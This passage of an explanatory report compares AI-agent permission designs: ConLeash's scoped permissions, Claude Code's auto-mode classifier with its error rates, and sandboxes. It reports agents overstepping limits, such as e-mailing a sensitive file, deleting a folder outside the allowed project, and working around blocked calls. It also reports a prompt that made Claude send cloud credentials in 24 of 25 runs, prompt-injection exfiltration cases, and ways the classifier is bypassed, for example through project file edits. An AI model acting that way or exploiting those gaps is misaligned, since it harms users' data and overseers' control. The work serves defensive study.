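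ConLeash also lets users set limits that no later approval overrides. In the example, the user says at the start that files from outside `/project/` must never go to external recipients. The agent then compresses a sensitive file from the home directory and tries to e-mail the archive. ConLeash passes the file's sensitivity label on to the archive and blocks the message without asking the user, even though the user had allowed the e-mail tool earlier.

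### How well scoped permission works

Li and colleagues built a benchmark of 984 traces (sequences of tool calls) based on 13 real MCP servers. ConLeash permitted 98.3% of the benign calls and caught 99.4% of the escalations, which were calls that went beyond what the simulated user had approved or broke one of the user's limits. They then replayed 50 real sessions, containing 1,435 calls, from six developers at two companies. ConLeash detected 278 (95.5%) of the 291 calls that crossed a boundary, while "Always Allow" detected none.

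Both tests score answers against ConLeash's own definition of a boundary, so they show that it applies its rules accurately, but not that the users would have objected to those 291 calls. The crossings make up a fifth of all calls, so asking about each one would produce about 20 questions in a session of 100 calls, the same number as asking about every mutating and high call in the office assistant's session. The questions would come at different points in a session, though, and approving a wider boundary could prevent some later ones.

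In the user study, 16 people handled some tasks with ConLeash and others with ordinary allow buttons. They chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary dialog, and the boundaries they had already set let 41.9% of calls run without a prompt. ConLeash's lasting permissions were scoped, so granting more of them is less worrying than it would be if each covered a whole tool. Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash and one had no preference. All 16 also said they would follow ConLeash over a model-based approver when ConLeash would prompt them and the approver classified the call as safe. That may be harder to do during busy everyday work than in an hour-long session with an author present. The study did not test whether people chose sensible boundaries over weeks of work.

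ConLeash's threat model excludes malicious MCP servers because a language model labels each call from the tool's specification and arguments. A server that describes a deleting tool as a search could therefore get its calls labeled "read". A fixed logic program then compares the labels, and this comparison is repeatable but cannot correct a wrong label. The model also mislabels some calls to honest servers, and in sessions with several servers these mistakes caused some unnecessary questions.

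ConLeash's rules also cannot express "allow for today" or distinguish a company's own e-mail domain from an outside one when someone adds guests to a calendar event. In the tests, labelling took 4.69 seconds per call and the comparison took 8.2 milliseconds. Li and colleagues expect stored labels to remove most of the labelling delay.

### Claude Code's auto mode

A host can also hand routine decisions to a second model. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have started in auto mode by default. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), version 2.1.283 extended this default to every plan. A project's settings file cannot switch the mode on, so a stranger's repository cannot control how closely the host checks calls.

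Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the order in which auto mode checks tool calls. Tools that cannot change anything run immediately, as do edits to files in the project folder, because developers can review and reverse those with version control. Shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and most other actions go to a classifier, which is a language model with instructions about what to block. Its first pass gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. A second pass reasons at more length about the calls the first one flagged.

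The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. The agent therefore cannot persuade it to approve a call, and text planted in a file reaches the classifier only if the agent copies it into a call. When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the host prompts the user.

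When an agent is denied permission, looking for another way spares the user an interruption if the only problem was that the first route was too risky. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that a workaround can feel like overreach if the user objected to the action's aim rather than to the particular permission.

Auto mode also sets aside standing rules that would allow arbitrary code to run. Such rules are common. Anthropic found in June 2026 that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands. It reported that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

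Anthropic published these error rates for the classifier:

| Test | Number of actions | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Real calls by Anthropic's staff | 10,000 | It blocked 0.4% of harmless calls. |
| Real cases in which the agent exceeded its instructions | 52 | It missed 17%. |
| Invented attempts to send data out | 1,000 | It missed 5.7%. |

The 17% is based on only 52 cases, so the true figure could lie roughly between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, when a user said "Clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, the classifier took this to cover a command that overwrites shared history. Like "Always Allow", it treated a general instruction as consent to a specific call.

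### The case for auto mode and its critics

Auto mode's strongest support comes from the experiment with 1,053 testers. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and the testers blocked 13.6%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers blocked only six that the classifier had allowed. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943, so a distracted person added almost nothing.

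Anthropic qualifies this claim by calling the change arguably a regression for someone who reads every request carefully. It still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to production systems.

Its other evidence is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may also have been doing different work.

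Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to test prompt injection with 72 scenarios, each run ten times. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence for the classifier, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models with no such check. The test produced better evidence for model approvers in a competitor's product, Codex, where attacks against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with automatic review. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer after the test. Willison (2026) hoped that Anthropic was right about prompt injection but wanted more independent confirmation.

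*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent stress test of auto mode, found much higher error rates when it was unclear how far the user's permission went. Across 128 scenarios from running software systems, auto mode let through 81% of the actions it should have stopped, according to a summary in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* Of 253 actions that changed something, 93 never reached the classifier because the agent made the change by editing a file in the project. The scenarios were ambiguous by design, so the 81% is not an estimate for everyday work. The file edits point to a more general weakness, because an edit inside the project is easy to reverse, but a settings file there can control systems elsewhere.

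Li and colleagues also ran their 50 real sessions through auto mode. It approved 1,428 of the 1,435 calls and caught six of the 291 boundary crossings. In one session, an agent with permission to work in `projectA` deleted a folder in `projectB`, which auto mode allowed as a local file operation. Li and colleagues do not regard this as a fault, because auto mode tries to judge whether a call is dangerous in itself, while ConLeash checks whether it goes beyond what the user has approved.

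A user who switches on auto mode consents once, to whatever the classifier will allow. The classifier can then authorise individual calls, but nobody has consented to those calls specifically. This is acceptable for work the user can inspect and undo. When a call sends a message to a customer, though, the user is responsible for a text and a recipient that no person has seen. A host could let the classifier approve or refuse lower-tier calls, but only refuse high-tier ones.

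### Sandboxes in place of questions

A sandbox can also replace most permission prompts. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced one for Claude Code's shell. Commands can write only inside the working folder and reach only approved servers, and the user sees a prompt when a command tries to exceed these limits. In Anthropic's internal use, this reduced permission prompts by 84%. Both limits are necessary because a command with unrestricted network access could send out whatever it can read, and one with unrestricted file access could tamper with other files to escape the sandbox.

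A sandbox can protect even a user who has been deceived. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic sent an employee a prompt that looked like routine instructions. One step was to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 times. A classifier that checks for departures from the user's wishes would find no departure here, because the user supplied the instruction. A sandbox that hides the credentials or blocks the address would have prevented the theft in every run.

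But a sandbox only enforces the limits someone has chosen, and it is easy to set them too wide. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that could reach Anthropic's own servers, since the product needs them. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make the agent upload the user's documents to those servers under an attacker's account. The sandbox allowed the upload because the servers were on its approved list. Anthropic now checks which account a request uses as well as where it goes.

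A more basic gap is that the sandbox for Claude Code's shell does not cover MCP servers. According to Anthropic's documentation, these servers and the built-in file tools run directly on the user's computer. Claude Cowork also runs local MCP servers outside its virtual machine, because some need to work with other programs on the computer. A remote server runs on its operator's machines, where the user's sandbox has no effect. In the office assistant, the sandbox could therefore restrict `run_command` while leaving `send_message` with full access to the mail account.

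Users can run the whole application in a container or virtual machine, which also restricts its local servers. That takes more work to set up, and each new tool may need another exception. Sandboxes and classifiers fail in different ways, so users don't always have to choose between them. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommends isolated environments even with the classifier switched on.

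### Fewer questions at better moments

Users reject 39% of Claude's plans and 3% of permission prompts, which suggests that people pay more attention when asked about the work as a whole. The two rates are not strictly comparable, since a user may reject a plan because it is clumsy, not because it is dangerous. But a plan comes once, before the user is absorbed in something else, and describes the task in terms the user already has in mind.

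Experienced users of Claude Code seem to have moved in this direction on their own. They approve calls automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting depends on the user noticing that something has gone wrong, which is harder when several agents run at once. For reversible calls, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, followed by a chance to undo. That would suit the 15 status changes in the office assistant's session.

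A countdown would not suit the five messages, because one that expires while the user is at lunch amounts to automatic approval. The assistant could instead collect them as drafts and present them together at the end of the afternoon. The user would then review them in one sitting, and seeing the recipients side by side would make a wrong address easier to spot. Customers would wait a few hours for replies, and the host would still have to bind each approval to the exact text and recipient shown.
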